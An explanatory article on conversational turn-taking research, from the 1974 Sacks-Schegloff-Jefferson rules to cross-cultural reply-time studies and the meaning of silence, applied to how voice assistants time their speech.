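# Pacing, Interruption and Turn-Taking Norms for Voice and Embodied Assistants

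## What does an assistant have to decide about timing?

Turn-taking is how people in a conversation sort out who speaks when. Modern research on it dates from the 1970s and has been mostly in sociology, linguistics and psychology. Engineers have had to take it up too, because voice assistants, phone agents and talking robots need a policy on when to talk. That policy has to cover how quickly to answer, when to keep quiet, when to show that one is listening, when to stop and when to speak first.

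A user asks a phone's assistant to save a new contact and starts to read the number off a business card: "oh two oh, seven nine four six". The next digits are hard to make out, so the user stops and tilts the card towards the light. Just as the user starts on the next digit, the assistant says the number seems too short and asks for it again.

*Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) reports repeated similar cases in a test of three voice systems on phone calls. A scripted carrier said "dieciocho mil... no, dieciocho mil quinientos" ("eighteen thousand... no, eighteen thousand five hundred"). Each system heard the line 13 times. Pipecat and LiveKit, which waited for the caller's turn to end before replying, mostly missed the correction. Eight of Pipecat's replies showed which amount it had understood, and in seven of them it was 18,000.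 Four of LiveKit's replies showed an amount, and it was 18,000 in all four. The text that reached the language model included the word for five hundred in only two of Pipecat's 13 calls and four of LiveKit's. OpenAI's GPT-Live, which listens while it talks, had the right amount in all seven replies that showed one.

### Who may speak next

Most later work on turn-taking starts from *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, 1974). The paper uses tape recordings of ordinary talk to examine how people without a chairman or an agreed order mostly manage to speak one at a time, with hardly any silence between turns.

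On their account a speaker builds a turn (one contribution, from taking the right to speak until giving it up) out of units. A unit can be a sentence, a clause, a phrase or a single word. Listeners can tell while a unit is still under way roughly what it will take to finish it, and the whole system leans on that. Someone who gets a turn has a right, at first, to one unit. The point where the unit could be complete is a transition-relevance place, where another person may fittingly start to speak. Three rules apply there, in this order:

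1. Selection. If the speaker has picked someone to go next, for instance by asking that person a question, the person picked has both the right and the duty to speak. Nobody else has either.
2. Self-selection. If the speaker has picked nobody, anyone else may start, though no one has to. Whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. Continuation. If nobody else starts, the speaker may go on, but need not.

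If the speaker continues, the three rules apply again at each later transition-relevance place until someone else takes over. The order of the rules matters because if selection and self-selection were open at the same moment, two people could each have a good claim to the same turn.

In line one of this four-line exchange between flatmates, Ana asks, "Ben, have you got the plumber's number?" In line two, Ben says, "It's on this card," pauses briefly, reads out "oh two oh, seven nine four six," stops to tilt the card, and finishes with "oh one two three, I think." Line three is Ana's "mhm", which overlaps Ben's first digits. In line four, Ana says, "I'll ring her tonight," starting just as Ben adds "I think".

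In line one, Ana selects Ben by naming him with her first word, but the turn doesn't pass to him until her question could be complete. In line two, "It's on this card" is a whole sentence, so a transition-relevance place follows it. Ben hasn't selected anyone, and Ana could self-select but doesn't, so Ben continues and the rules start over at the next possible end. Anyone who knows how long a London number is can hear that "seven nine four six" leaves it unfinished, so when Ben stops to tilt the card, no rule lets Ana take the turn. With her "mhm" in line three, she claims no turn and passes up the one she could have taken after "card". By line four the number is complete, Ben has again selected nobody, and Ana self-selects.

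She overlaps with "I think" for a syllable or two, a kind of overlap the 1974 account predicts. The first person to start gets the turn, so there is a reason to start early, and speakers often add a few words to a unit that was already complete. In one of the original recordings, the answer to a question about someone's name overlaps with a trailing "please sir".

A transition-relevance place is an opening where a listener could start speaking, and listeners leave many of them unused. To find these unused openings, Umair, Sarathy and de Ruiter (2024), in *Large Language Models Know What To Say But Not When To Speak*, played 55 long turns from student conversations to 118 people and asked them to murmur something like "hmm" wherever a response seemed possible. A turn of about half a minute drew an average of 159 murmurs from some 59 listeners, so each listener heard, on average, between two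 and three openings where the original speaker had kept talking.

### Gap, pause, overlap, interruption, backchannel

The floor is the recognised right to speak at a given moment. A gap is silence between the end of one person's turn and the start of another's, like the short silence before Ben answers. A pause is silence inside one person's turn, like the one when Ben has trouble with the card. Sacks and colleagues would have counted the silence before Ben's answer as his pause, because Ana had picked him to speak next. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, count every silence at a change of speaker as a gap, which is the simpler usage.

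While it lasted, the silence after "It's on this card" could have become either a gap between speakers or a pause within one speaker's turn. It became a pause only because Ben spoke next. Sacks and colleagues noticed this ambiguity, which causes much of the trouble machines have with turn-taking. It also affected the testing equipment in the Spanish phone calls. GPT-Live sometimes paused in the middle of a reply, the equipment treated two seconds of silence as the end of the turn and played the carrier's next line, and GPT-Live then resumed. This accounts for 22 of the 26 times the two voices overlapped.

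Overlap is any stretch in which two parties speak at once, whether or not anyone minds. Ana's "mhm" and her early start in line four both count, though Ben probably wouldn't object to either. The "mhm" is also a backchannel, a short listening signal that does not claim the floor. An interruption is overlap that people hear as taking the floor from someone who had not finished. Ana never interrupts, but she would have if she had started talking about her plans for the evening while Ben was squinting at the card, and talked over the rest of the number.

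Overlapping speech is common and mostly harmless. In 348 American telephone conversations that Levinson and Torreira analysed, both people were talking at once for only 3.8% of the time, although 30% of the changes of speaker involved some overlap. In a sample of 200 overlaps, they found a backchannel or a brief word of agreement in 73%. On these figures, an assistant that treated every overlap as an interruption would be wrong most of the time.

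### Why listeners have to predict

The typical gap between speakers in a conversation is around 200 milliseconds, though averages differ between languages. Preparing to speak takes much longer. A person needs about 600 milliseconds to start naming a picture: roughly 175 to settle on the concept, 75 to find the word, 80 to retrieve its sounds, 125 to arrange them in syllables and 145 to prepare the mouth. Starting a sentence about a simple scene takes about 1,500 milliseconds. If Ben had started thinking of an answer only after Ana finished her question, the gap would have been at least three times the usual length.

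Listeners probably don't wait for silence before starting most replies, even when they have prepared them in advance. Levinson and Torreira estimate that reacting to silence with a prepared reply would take about 550 milliseconds. Consonants such as p and t close the mouth for up to 180 milliseconds, so a listener needs about 200 to be sure that the speaker has stopped, and choosing between two prepared replies takes another 350. In the recordings they review, between 70 and 82% of speaker changes happen within 500 milliseconds. Critics had pointed out that more than 40% of the intervals are longer than 200 milliseconds and might be reactions to silence. Levinson and Torreira allow that a minority may be, but their estimate still seems to me enough to rule this out for the quick majority.

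A quiz experiment that Levinson and Torreira describe gives more direct evidence. Participants answered questions aloud while electrodes recorded their brain activity. Some questions gave the key clue early ("Which character, also called 007, appears in the famous movies?") and others kept it until the end. Signs of speech preparation appeared within half a second of the clue, even when the question had about a second left. Levinson and Torreira conclude that listeners recognize early what kind of reply is needed, prepare it, and hold it back until they hear the turn ending, from its melody, a drawn-out last syllable or the completion of the sentence. A later review, *Timing in Conversation*, gives the example of a café customer who needs to hear little more than "What can" to know that it is time to order.

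A machine may need less time than a person to prepare a reply, but silence alone is no better a guide to whether the speaker has finished. In the Turkish recordings used in *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026), a system that replies after a fixed silence has to wait 1.38 seconds at the end of every turn to avoid interrupting the speaker at more than one in ten pauses.

### Six decisions

An assistant in a conversation has six things to decide between, and the phone number can illustrate all of them.

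- Start: take the floor once the user has read the last digit.
- Wait: stay silent while the user tilts the card.
- Acknowledge: murmur "mhm" after the first group of digits and leave the floor where it is.
- Talk on through overlap: keep reading the number back when the user says "yeah" over it.
- Yield: stop reading it back when the user says "no, seven *five*".
- Open a conversation: mention later, unasked, that the plumber's number is a digit short.

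*A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar set of responses: continue, stop, wait, backchannel, ignore and initiate. It distinguishes continuing to talk over a user's backchannel from ignoring a voice that isn't the user's, such as a television. It also puts both answering a question and speaking unprompted under "initiate". This grouping is convenient for describing a system's states but less useful for judging its conduct, because the user asked for the answer but not for the unprompted remark.

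An assistant can easily confuse when to keep talking with when to yield, because both situations begin with the user making a sound while the assistant is speaking. Lu and colleagues say that stopping needlessly is the failure users complain about most. *Everything Counts* (2025), a close study of people talking with a GPT voice agent, describes a French-speaking user who gives small responses as the agent talks, as a polite listener would. Each time, the agent breaks off mid-sentence, comments on her response as if she had taken a turn, and then goes back to what it was doing. When the user does want to speak, Lu and colleagues think the assistant should be silent within about 200 milliseconds.

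Opening a conversation differs from other timing decisions because no turn comes before it. In one of the 1974 recordings, two people stayed silent for 90 seconds after a compliment about a sweater, though both were free to speak at any point.

A system's design determines how many of these decisions it can make. A turn-based system waits for the user's turn to end before replying, and it usually relies on a separate component, a turn detector, to identify that point. Drawing on their work at OpenAI, Uberti and Malkani explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (2026) that the user gets cut off if the detector guesses too soon, and the reply feels sluggish if it guesses too late. A full-duplex system listens and can speak at the same time. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), such a model can choose many times a second whether to speak, keep listening,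 pause or interrupt. Most speech models were still turn-based when *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025) surveyed them. OpenAI put GPT-Live into ChatGPT in July 2026 and offered it to outside developers that September (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026). The full-duplex label is a weak guide to what a system can do, because Lu and colleagues found more than a dozen systems described that way with quite different abilities.

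### Good behaviour as well as speed

Even a system with no delay would have to choose between these six, and the 1974 rules would only partly help. They determine who may speak, but not whether a listener should use an opening. A listener "may, but need not" self-select, and Sacks and colleagues say that the turn-taking system makes no provision for what a turn contains. Speaking out of place and failing to speak up also hurt different people.

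Interrupting hurts the speaker, especially one who pauses for a long time, such as someone searching for a word in a second language. Waiting longer helps that person but delays the reply to everyone else, by 1.38 seconds a turn in the Turkish case. People also read meaning into long silences. Levinson and Torreira report that gaps of 700 milliseconds or more tend to go with unwelcome answers. In one phone call, a man asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, hears nothing for two seconds, and answers "Probably not" himself. So an assistant that waits only to avoid interrupting may well sound reluctant.

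Holding back can also cause more serious problems. Peng, Nuchged and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed*, describe a tutor whose student is explaining reasoning based on a misconception. If the tutor waits until the student asks for help, the error may shape the rest of the explanation. A warning about an unsafe action has to come before the action, and the person in danger may not be the one talking.

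Patience still has some merit as a default. Sacks and colleagues observe that when only two parties are talking, a listener who lets an opening pass can count on getting another. An assistant therefore usually loses little by waiting. But no fixed delay is right in every case. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) argue in *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure* that the right moment depends on what the speaker is doing. When a question trails off into a second and a half of silence, the speaker may need an immediate answer, or may still be thinking aloud and need the assistant to wait.

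### Timing as an alignment target

An alignment target is what an AI system's behaviour ought to match. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) separates the choice of a target, which is a question of values, from the technical work of building a system that meets it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022), in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, proposed aligning conversational agents with norms of good conversation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that a general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of an assistant's role rather than each individual's preferences. Timing fits that view fairly well, because most people can recognise a good listener even though few could say what length of pause they prefer.

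The target is a set of timing norms that state when an assistant should speak, wait, acknowledge, continue or stop. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) sets six criteria for a good target, including that it gives real guidance and that the people it affects would endorse it and can inspect it. In practice, someone must also be able to state each timing norm, train a system on it and check whether the system complies.

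"Be a patient listener" doesn't specify when an assistant should stay quiet. *Souffleur* (2026), a voice agent with a companion display, has a more specific instruction: while the person is audibly in mid-thought, the agent may say only "Mm." or "Go on." When a user is giving a phone number, a norm might be to say nothing beyond "mhm" until they have given as many digits as the number needs. A developer can record people reading numbers off cards, including their pauses, and reward a model for staying quiet. Training is likely to matter because an instruction alone can fail. When Peng and colleagues had speakers tell two models at the outset to interrupt if they heard anything wrong, it made little difference. After training, a tester can play new recordings and count how often the assistant takes its turn too early.

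The norm has to be set before anyone looks at the results. Otherwise an assistant that interrupted and happened to guess the last three digits would be judged well timed. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes the same point about alignment in general, warning against inferring the target from outcomes afterwards. The phone-number norm also still lacks a time limit, for the user who has given up on the card and is waiting for help.

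## How much does the speed of turn-taking differ between cultures?

A time limit on the phone-number norm that suits users in Copenhagen might not suit users in Tokyo. Anthropologists have long reported large differences in how people of different cultures time their talk. ALTA Language Services' *Do language and culture impact the way we take turns talking?* mentions anecdotes of daylong pauses among Scandinavians and of Antiguans who almost talk at once. In *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, Stivers, Enfield and colleagues (2009) tested such reports by timing replies in ten languages. Average reply times in the fastest and slowest languages differed by less than half a second.

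### Ten languages, one kind of question

The sample mixed major world languages with small, unwritten ones such as Tzeltal (a Mayan language of Mexico), Yélî Dnye (Papua New Guinea) and ǂĀkhoe Haiǁom (Namibia). The researchers filmed everyday talk. The American recordings show spontaneous conversations among two to five adults (Stivers, 2010, *An overview of the question-response system in American English conversation*).

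The team timed only yes/no questions and the responses to them. The silence after a question can be attributed to the person asked, whereas after most other turns anyone could speak next. Yes/no questions are also easy to find. They were the most common type of question in all ten languages (Tian 2021) and made up 234 of the 321 questions in the Dutch recordings (Englert 2010).

Replies to yes/no questions might still be unusually quick or slow. *The intersection of turn-taking and repair* reports that the team checked this in Dutch by comparing question–answer pairs with a random sample of speaker changes, and found no statistically significant difference. That offers some reassurance about Dutch but doesn't settle the matter for the other nine languages.

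The measure is the time from the end of the question to the start of the response. Zero means the response began exactly as the question ended, a positive number is a gap, and a negative number is an overlap. Levinson and Torreira point out that a response could start with a word, a nod or an audible breath. A voice assistant can't detect nods and may not detect breaths, so it would measure many of the same replies as slower.

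| Language | Mean reply time (ms) | Difference from the average of the ten (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 7 | −222 |
| Tzeltal | 67 | −162 |
| Yélî Dnye | 71 | −158 |
| Dutch | 108 | −121 |
| Korean | 182 | −47 |
| English | 236 | +7 |
| Italian | 309 | +80 |
| Lao | 419 | +190 |
| ǂĀkhoe Haiǁom | 423 | +194 |
| Danish | 468 | +239 |

The ten language means average 229 ms, and each is within 250 ms of that average. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* gives the overall mean as 208 ms, presumably because it pools all the replies, which gives more weight to languages with more of them. Danish is slightly more than 250 ms from that figure. Cavalcanti and Skantze (2025), *"Dyadosyncrasy", Idiosyncrasy and Demographic Factors in Turn-Taking*, gives the Danish mean as 489 ms, but the sign-language overview gives a more precise figure of 468.88 ms, so 489 is probably an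 error.

Mean reply times make the languages look further apart than most of the replies were. Language Log's *Speaker-change offsets* (2013) quotes the modes and medians from the 2009 paper. The most common reply time was between 0 and 200 ms in every language, and 0 ms overall. The medians ranged from 0 ms in English, Japanese, Tzeltal and Yélî Dnye to 300 ms in Danish, Lao and ǂĀkhoe Haiǁom. About half of the English replies had begun by the time the question ended, but a minority of slow ones pulled the mean up to 236 ms.

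The same factors affected the speed of replies in all the languages studied. Answers came faster than non-answers such as "I don't know", and confirmations came faster than disconfirmations. Replies that included a nod, head shake or squint came faster than those using speech alone, and people replied faster when the questioner was looking at them. Levinson and Torreira add, from the same project's unpublished data, that questions with words like "who" or "why" got slower replies than yes/no questions across the languages.

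### Are the differences only a matter of speed?

Stivers and colleagues conclude that local variations are "quantitative only". In their view, all ten communities use the same system, which avoids overlap and keeps silences short, but at slightly different speeds. If so, the anthropologists' stories come from listeners so used to their own tempo that a small departure from it feels like a different attitude to talk. Levinson goes further in a later book chapter, *Universal Properties of Interaction*. He argues that grammars vary enormously, while the norms of informal conversation may have almost no exceptions if they are stated carefully enough to leave room for local custom. That condition matters, because a careful enough statement could accommodate most counterexamples. He doesn't think people take turns merely to hear each other, because experiments show that speech masks other speech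 rather poorly, and he suspects that turn-taking is older than language.

*The effects of processing and sequence organization on the timing of turn taking* compares mean response times across languages, which range from 7 to 468 ms, with the about 600 ms needed to plan a single word. Even the average reply in Danish, the slowest language, comes too soon for the speaker to have started planning at the end of the question. Preparing a reply while listening is therefore unlikely to be a local custom, which supports the idea of a single turn-taking system.

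But the conclusion also depends partly on the method. Stivers and colleagues recorded one number per reply, so they could only find differences in that number. The result could still have contradicted their conclusion, for instance if the most common gap in some language had been a full second, but it didn't. The method could not detect a community in which people respond at other places in a turn, or one in which a question doesn't oblige anyone to reply.

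Ten languages is also a small sample, and at least one other language seems to fall well outside their range. *Expanded transition spaces* reports that in recordings of Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, the average gap between question and answer was 750 ms, and about half of all silences lasted more than 900 ms. The average gap is 521 ms above that of the ten languages, about twice the supposed limit of 250 ms. It is also long enough for a Garrwa speaker to plan a one-word answer after the question has ended, so the arithmetic about planning doesn't apply. However, the Garrwa average rests on only 62 question–answer pairs, and *Expanded transition spaces* warns that differences in method rule out a direct comparison with the 2009 results, though it reads its own as broadly in line with them. The Garrwa results are stronger evidence against the 250 ms band than against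 the idea of a shared system.

Informal talk is another restriction, and for assistants perhaps a more important one, because much of what people do with an assistant is closer to a service call than to a chat with friends. Levinson and Torreira cite a project in which people arranged travel over the telephone. The geometric mean gap was 363 ms in German, 380 in English and 389 in Japanese. Japanese speakers, who were 229 ms faster than English speakers in casual talk, were 9 ms slower here. Some of this reversal may be an artefact. A geometric mean can't include negative numbers, so these figures must leave out the overlaps, and overlaps account for a good deal of the Japanese speed. In the 2009 recordings 40% of Japanese answers overlapped the question by 120 ms or more, against 13.5% of Lao answers, according to *Turn-timing in signed conversations*. (Sign Language of the Netherlands came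 out at 29.8%, well inside the range of the spoken languages.)

In *Multilingual Turn-taking Prediction Using Voice Activity Projection*, Inoue, Jiang and colleagues (2024) compared the English, Mandarin and Japanese recordings they used to train a single turn-taking model. Pauses within a turn were longer in the Japanese recordings. But the Japanese speakers were playing travel agents and customers, while the English and Mandarin speakers were chatting on the phone, so we can't tell from these recordings whether the longer pauses are typical of Japanese conversation or of travel-agency conversations.

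Results for a single language also vary widely between studies. Levinson and Torreira list three other averages for English, of 410, 460 and 480 ms, all far above the 236 ms in the table. For Dutch, they list −78 ms, compared with 108 ms in the table. These differences of up to 244 ms are as large as those between many pairs of languages. They come from the choice of recordings and what each team counted as a turn.

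Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2022), in *From text to talk*, addressed several of these limits. They collected recordings of informal conversation in 24 languages from 12 unrelated families and timed all 674,223 changes of speaker in the two-person stretches, including turns of every kind. The averages for most languages again fell within a fairly narrow band. The overall mean transition time was only 59 ms, and 46% of turns began slightly before the previous one ended.

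The 59 ms average is probably lower than the usual figure of 200 ms because the two count different things. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld included backchannels, and each one that overlaps the other person's talk lowers the average. *Human turn-taking development*, a review of how children learn to take turns, instead cites the 59 ms as a sign that adults may be much faster than the usual figure suggests. The figures for questions are a better guide to how soon an assistant should answer one.

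Dingemanse and Liesenfeld also found a difference in how often people signal that they are listening, which doesn't look like a difference in tempo. They took 100 random 80-second stretches of conversation in each language and counted the most common listening signal, "eung" in Korean and "mhm" in English. It made up 21% of turns in Korean and about 9% in English. In Korean, 73% of these signals overlapped the other person's speech, against 39% in English. They infer that a listening signal is appropriate at more points in a Korean conversation. If a developer adapts an English assistant for Korea only by making it answer 54 ms sooner, the difference between the two means in the table, it will still give these signals less than half as often as a Korean listener would. So "quantitative only" seems about right for how fast people answer questions, but doubtful for what they do while someone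 else is speaking.

### Pairs and persons

People who share a language also differ from one another. The standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of the ten language means in the table is about 170 ms. Cavalcanti and Skantze computed each speaker's average in each of 10,950 American telephone calls, and the standard deviation of those averages was 228 ms. The two studies measured somewhat different things, and an average from a call of ten minutes or less is noisy. Even so, the variation between American calls seems to be at least as large as the variation between the languages in the table.

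In each call, two randomly paired strangers discussed an assigned topic. Many of the 11,684 speakers took part in two to four calls, each with a different partner, so Cavalcanti and Skantze could test whether timing depends on the speaker or the pair. They fitted a statistical model to predict a speaker's average timing in a call from sex, age, topic, speaker identity and pair identity. They then removed one factor at a time and measured how much less of the variation the model explained.

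| Factor | Share of variation lost without it |
|---|---|
| Pair | 41.5% |
| Speaker | 12.8% |
| Topic | 0.9% |
| Sex | 0.9% |
| Age | 0.8% |

The effect of the pair is called "dyadosyncrasy", from "dyad", a group of two, and "idiosyncrasy". If a woman answers quickly in one call, her partner probably does too, but she may be much slower with her next partner. Levinson and Torreira similarly report that people adjust their gaps to those of whoever they are talking to, and change them again with a new partner.

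The figure for the pair also includes any effect of the occasion, because each pair spoke only once and the model can't separate the two. A poor line, a late hour or a subject that both people disliked would all count as dyadosyncrasy. Cavalcanti and Skantze suspect that the effect would be stronger among people who know each other, but they can't test this with their data.

Demographic groups matter very little by comparison. In another large set of American calls, Language Log found a median gap of 30 ms when two women were talking and 130 ms when two men were. That 100 ms difference is larger than all but one of the differences between adjacent languages in the first table. Yet sex alone accounts for only 3.2% of the variation in Cavalcanti and Skantze's calls, and for under 1% once the model includes speakers and pairs. Education made practically no difference, and they dropped it from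 the model. Gaps were longer for topics such as perjury, drug testing and bioterrorism than for films and hobbies, but topic also accounts for less than 1% of the variation.

Young children are unusually slow to reply. Levinson and Torreira report that five-year-olds still take around a second. The difference in reply time between a Danish five-year-old and a Danish adult is probably larger than the difference between Danish and Japanese adults.

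Cavalcanti and Skantze recommend that models of turn-taking account for the habits of each speaker and each pair, as well as the last few seconds of talk. They see this as difficult for assistants because the assistant is half of the pair. If users adjust to an assistant as they do to other people, a system that learns from a user's gaps between turns will partly be learning from its own gaps.

### Dutch and Italian

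Mean reply times are 108 ms in Dutch and 309 ms in Italian, a difference of about 200 ms. Individual replies would still overlap considerably if reply times in both languages followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 300 ms. With the means rounded to 100 and 300 ms, about two thirds of Dutch replies would fall between −200 and 400 ms, and about two thirds of Italian replies between 0 and 600 ms. These 600 ms ranges overlap by 400 ms.

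If one Dutch reply and one Italian reply are chosen at random, the Italian reply will be slower 68% of the time. The difference between them has a mean of 200 ms and a standard deviation of 300 × √2, or about 424 ms. The best way to guess the language from the length of the gap alone is to choose Dutch below 200 ms and Italian above it, which is right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

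An assistant usually knows the language and has to predict the gap. With equal numbers of Dutch and Italian replies, the variance of the gaps (the square of the standard deviation) has two parts. Each language's mean lies 100 ms from the joint mean of 200 ms, which contributes 100² = 10,000, and the spread within each language contributes 300² = 90,000. Language therefore accounts for 10% of the variance. An assistant that always predicts 200 ms has a typical error of √100,000, or about 316 ms. Using the right mean for the language reduces the error to 300 ms, an improvement of about 16 ms.

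The bell curve simplifies the real distribution, which has a long tail of slow replies. The assumed spread is, if anything, too narrow. It would put 91% of Dutch replies under half a second, but only 70 to 82% of speaker changes were that fast in the recordings that Levinson and Torreira review. With a wider spread, knowing a speaker's language would be even less useful for predicting how quickly they reply.

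The difference shows up over many replies. The average of 50 independent replies has a standard error of 300/√50, or about 42 ms, so an Italian average will almost always be longer than a Dutch one. But even a visitor who has learned the local average from a long conversation can't predict how soon the next person will answer.

Knowing how quickly a particular person tends to reply is more useful than knowing their language. Suppose speakers' averages within a language vary from one conversation to the next by 228 ms, as they did in the American calls. Differences between speakers and conversations then account for 228², or about 52,000, of the 90,000 ms² variance within each language. An assistant that knew this user's average for today would have a typical error of √38,000, or 195 ms, down from 300 ms. That improves the prediction by up to 105 ms, compared with 16 ms for knowing the language.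 The actual improvement would be smaller, because the assistant has to estimate the average from a handful of replies and part of the 228 ms is noise.

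## What do silence, overlap and listening sounds mean in different places?

A reply that comes a second late can mean different things, even if an assistant can predict the user's normal reply time to within 200 ms. The user might be reluctant, or might be searching for a word in a second language. Researchers have studied what these delays mean by living with people and asking them, by counting what happens in recordings, and by playing altered recordings to listeners. Their results can look contradictory, partly because they weren't always studying the same kind of silence.

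### Silence among the Western Apache

The anthropologist Keith Basso spent sixteen months between 1964 and 1969 in Cibecue, a Western Apache settlement of 800 people in Arizona. *To Give up on Words* (Basso, 1970) uses observation and interviews to describe six situations in which people there kept quiet. Basso rejects the explanations in popular books of the time, which put the supposed silence of American Indians down to "instinctive dignity", a poor language or a lack of warmth.

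| Situation | Who keeps quiet | Reasons people gave |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting a stranger | Both people | A new relationship is serious and takes time |
| Early courtship | Both, and girls especially | Shyness; a girl who talks readily seems experienced with men |
| A child's return from boarding school | The parents | The child may have changed and may now look down on them |
| Being shouted at | The person shouted at | Someone enraged is temporarily "crazy", and an answer may make it worse |
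| Meeting someone recently bereaved | Nearly everyone | Speech is an effort for the bereaved, and grief can turn to anger |
| A curing ceremony | Everyone except the medicine man and any aides, towards the patient | Supernatural power has made the patient holy and possibly harmful |

Some of these silences were very long. One man told Basso about a four-man cattle roundup on which two strangers worked and camped together for three days without speaking to each other. On the fourth night, one of them said he had been watching the other and knew he was all right, and after that they "talked a lot". Nobody had introduced them, because people in Cibecue thought introductions presumptuous. They tended to assume that a stranger who started chatting at once was drunk or wanted something, such as money or a lift.

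Basso thinks one explanation covers all six cases. In each, somebody's standing has become uncertain, so the others don't know how that person will behave or how to behave in return. They keep quiet until they know. When he asked why someone had been silent, people always told him who else was there. The same people talked freely once the uncertainty had passed. Friends chatted with a patient up to the start of a curing ceremony, then stopped until the next morning. Basso saw more than 75 of these ceremonies and only six breaches of the rule, four by drunks and two by people waking a patient who had fallen asleep.

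Basso's explanation is plausible, but he based it on the same cases it explains, and "uncertain standing" is vague enough to cover many situations. He also left out silences that seemed to show respect for people in authority, because he had too little material on them. In a preliminary report, Priscilla Mowrer, herself Navajo, found similar silences in courtship, anger, mourning and curing ceremonies on the Navajo reservation, which gives the explanation some support from a neighbouring people who speak a related language. Palmer (1985) adds that much of what Basso describes is sparse speech rather than complete silence.

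The silence does not typically follow a question in any of the six situations. Under the 1974 rules, nobody has selected a next speaker, so anyone may talk and no one has to. Basso's work therefore gives no reason to think that a Western Apache speaker will be slow to answer a friend's question, or that the friend would read nothing into an unusually late answer.

### The silent Finn

Finns have a similar reputation. In *The Silent Finn*, Lehtonen and Sajavaara (1985) described Finnish speakers as comfortable with long silences, sparing with listening sounds and reluctant to interrupt. Later writers on intercultural communication repeated the description until it became a textbook example. Olbertz-Siitonen and Siitonen (2015) reviewed this literature in *The Silence of the Finns* and called the description an academic myth. They argue that little recorded conversation supports it and that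 it grew largely through scholars citing one another. Their review doesn't establish that Finns are talkative, but a designer who lengthens an assistant's pauses for Finland based on this literature may be relying on a stereotype.

Japan is another standard example of a culture that values silence, but Japanese speakers had the shortest mean reply time of the ten languages in the last section. Both can be true, because people can admire reserve at a formal meeting and still answer a friend's yes/no question as soon as it ends. A culture's regard for silence is therefore a poor basis for predicting how quickly its speakers reply in casual conversation.

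### Why a late answer sounds like a no

In an American recording, one speaker asks, "D'they have a good cook there?" After 1.7 seconds of silence, the same speaker asks, "Nothing special?", and the other person says no, everybody takes turns. The questioner took the silence as a sign of disappointing news and rephrased the question so that "no" would agree with it.

Conversation analysts call a response that goes along with a question, offer or request "preferred", and one that blocks it "dispreferred". The terms describe what is socially smoother, not what anyone wants. In *Never say no*, Bögels, Kendrick and Levinson (2015) give the example of someone who feels obliged to offer a guest the last of the chocolates while hoping the guest won't take it, where accepting is still the preferred response. A blunt refusal can strain a relationship, so people tend to lead up to one, and for decades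 analysts taught that refusals come late.

That teaching rested mostly on single cases and small collections. To test it, Kendrick and Torreira (2015), in *The Timing and Construction of Preference*, searched 185 telephone calls for every request, offer, invitation, proposal and suggestion, and timed 195 responses, of which 123 were acceptances and 72 were refusals. The most common delay before the first word was about 250 ms for both. Most refusals came about as quickly as acceptances.

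The difference appeared only among the slow replies. A quarter of the refusals came after more than 700 ms, compared with 9% of the acceptances. Kendrick and Torreira also separated plain acceptances from qualified ones, such as "yes, as far as I know" or an "okay" said in a flat, reluctant voice. Their percentages are as follows.

| Response | Before about 700 ms | After about 700 ms |
|---|---|---|
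| Plain acceptance | 85 | 2 |
| Qualified acceptance | 27 | 9 |
| Refusal | 54 | 18 |

After 700 ms of silence, 18 of 29 replies (62%) were refusals, compared with 37% of replies overall. Only two of the 29 were a plain yes, so a long silence is better evidence of some difficulty than of a refusal. Kendrick and Torreira write that very late replies are refusals "with very few exceptions", which is too strong for these counts unless a grudging yes counts as a refusal. A quick reply is also poor evidence of a yes, since three quarters of the refusals came before 700 ms.

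People often make a sound before they refuse. In one call, Rose invites Bea over for coffee that morning. After 151 ms, Bea makes a sort of laugh, takes a breath and says "well". Her refusal ("that's awfully sweet of you", followed by an explanation about a newspaper advertisement) starts at 767 ms. About 45% of refusals began with an audible breath or a click of the tongue, compared with 17% of acceptances. So a person on the line can often hear that a refusal is coming when a transcript shows only a gap.

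Some refusals were very fast. Kendrick and Torreira found 18 refusals with no softening, and a third of them started before the other person had finished. In one of them, Leslie offers Joy some frozen fruit as thanks for a favour, and Joy cuts in with "Oh Les for goodness sake". Hesitating would have suggested that Joy wanted to be paid. Delay seems to go with awkwardness, and here it would have been awkward to accept.

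How long a reply can take before it counts as late also depends on the medium. Rendle-Short (2015) counted replies to requests and invitations in 329 text-message exchanges and found that replies that took more than a minute were much more likely to be a "no".

Bögels and colleagues tested how listeners interpret a delay, which these counts don't measure. Participants listened to short dialogues while electrodes recorded their brain activity. A "no" that came 300 ms after the question produced a stronger N400, a brain response associated with words that don't fit what the listener expects, than a "yes" after the same delay. After a second of silence the difference disappeared, which suggests that listeners no longer expected a "yes" more than a "no".

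### The same delay in different countries

In an American study by Roberts, Francis and Morgan (2006), listeners heard staged phone calls in which one friend asked another for a lift and got the reply "Sure!" Only the silence before the reply varied, lasting 0, 600 or 1,200 ms. The longer the silence, the less willing the friend who replied sounded.

Roberts, Margutti and Takano (2011), in *Judgments Concerning the Valence of Inter-Turn Silence*, repeated this with American, Italian and Japanese listeners in their home countries, using calls in each group's own language and the same three delays. Some calls contained a request, and others an opinion that the second speaker agreed with. Ratings of willingness or agreement fell as the silence grew in all three groups. The groups' average ratings also differed, and Japanese listeners were reportedly the most tolerant of long silences and Italians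 the least.

This is fairly good evidence that people in quite different societies hear a late "yes" as a weaker one. It is weaker evidence about how long a delay has to be before listeners become uneasy. With only three delays tested, a group that becomes uneasy at 300 ms and one that becomes uneasy at 550 ms could produce much the same ratings. The listeners were also judging strangers in a staged call, so they lacked the history that friends share and couldn't see a nod that might have filled the gap face to face.

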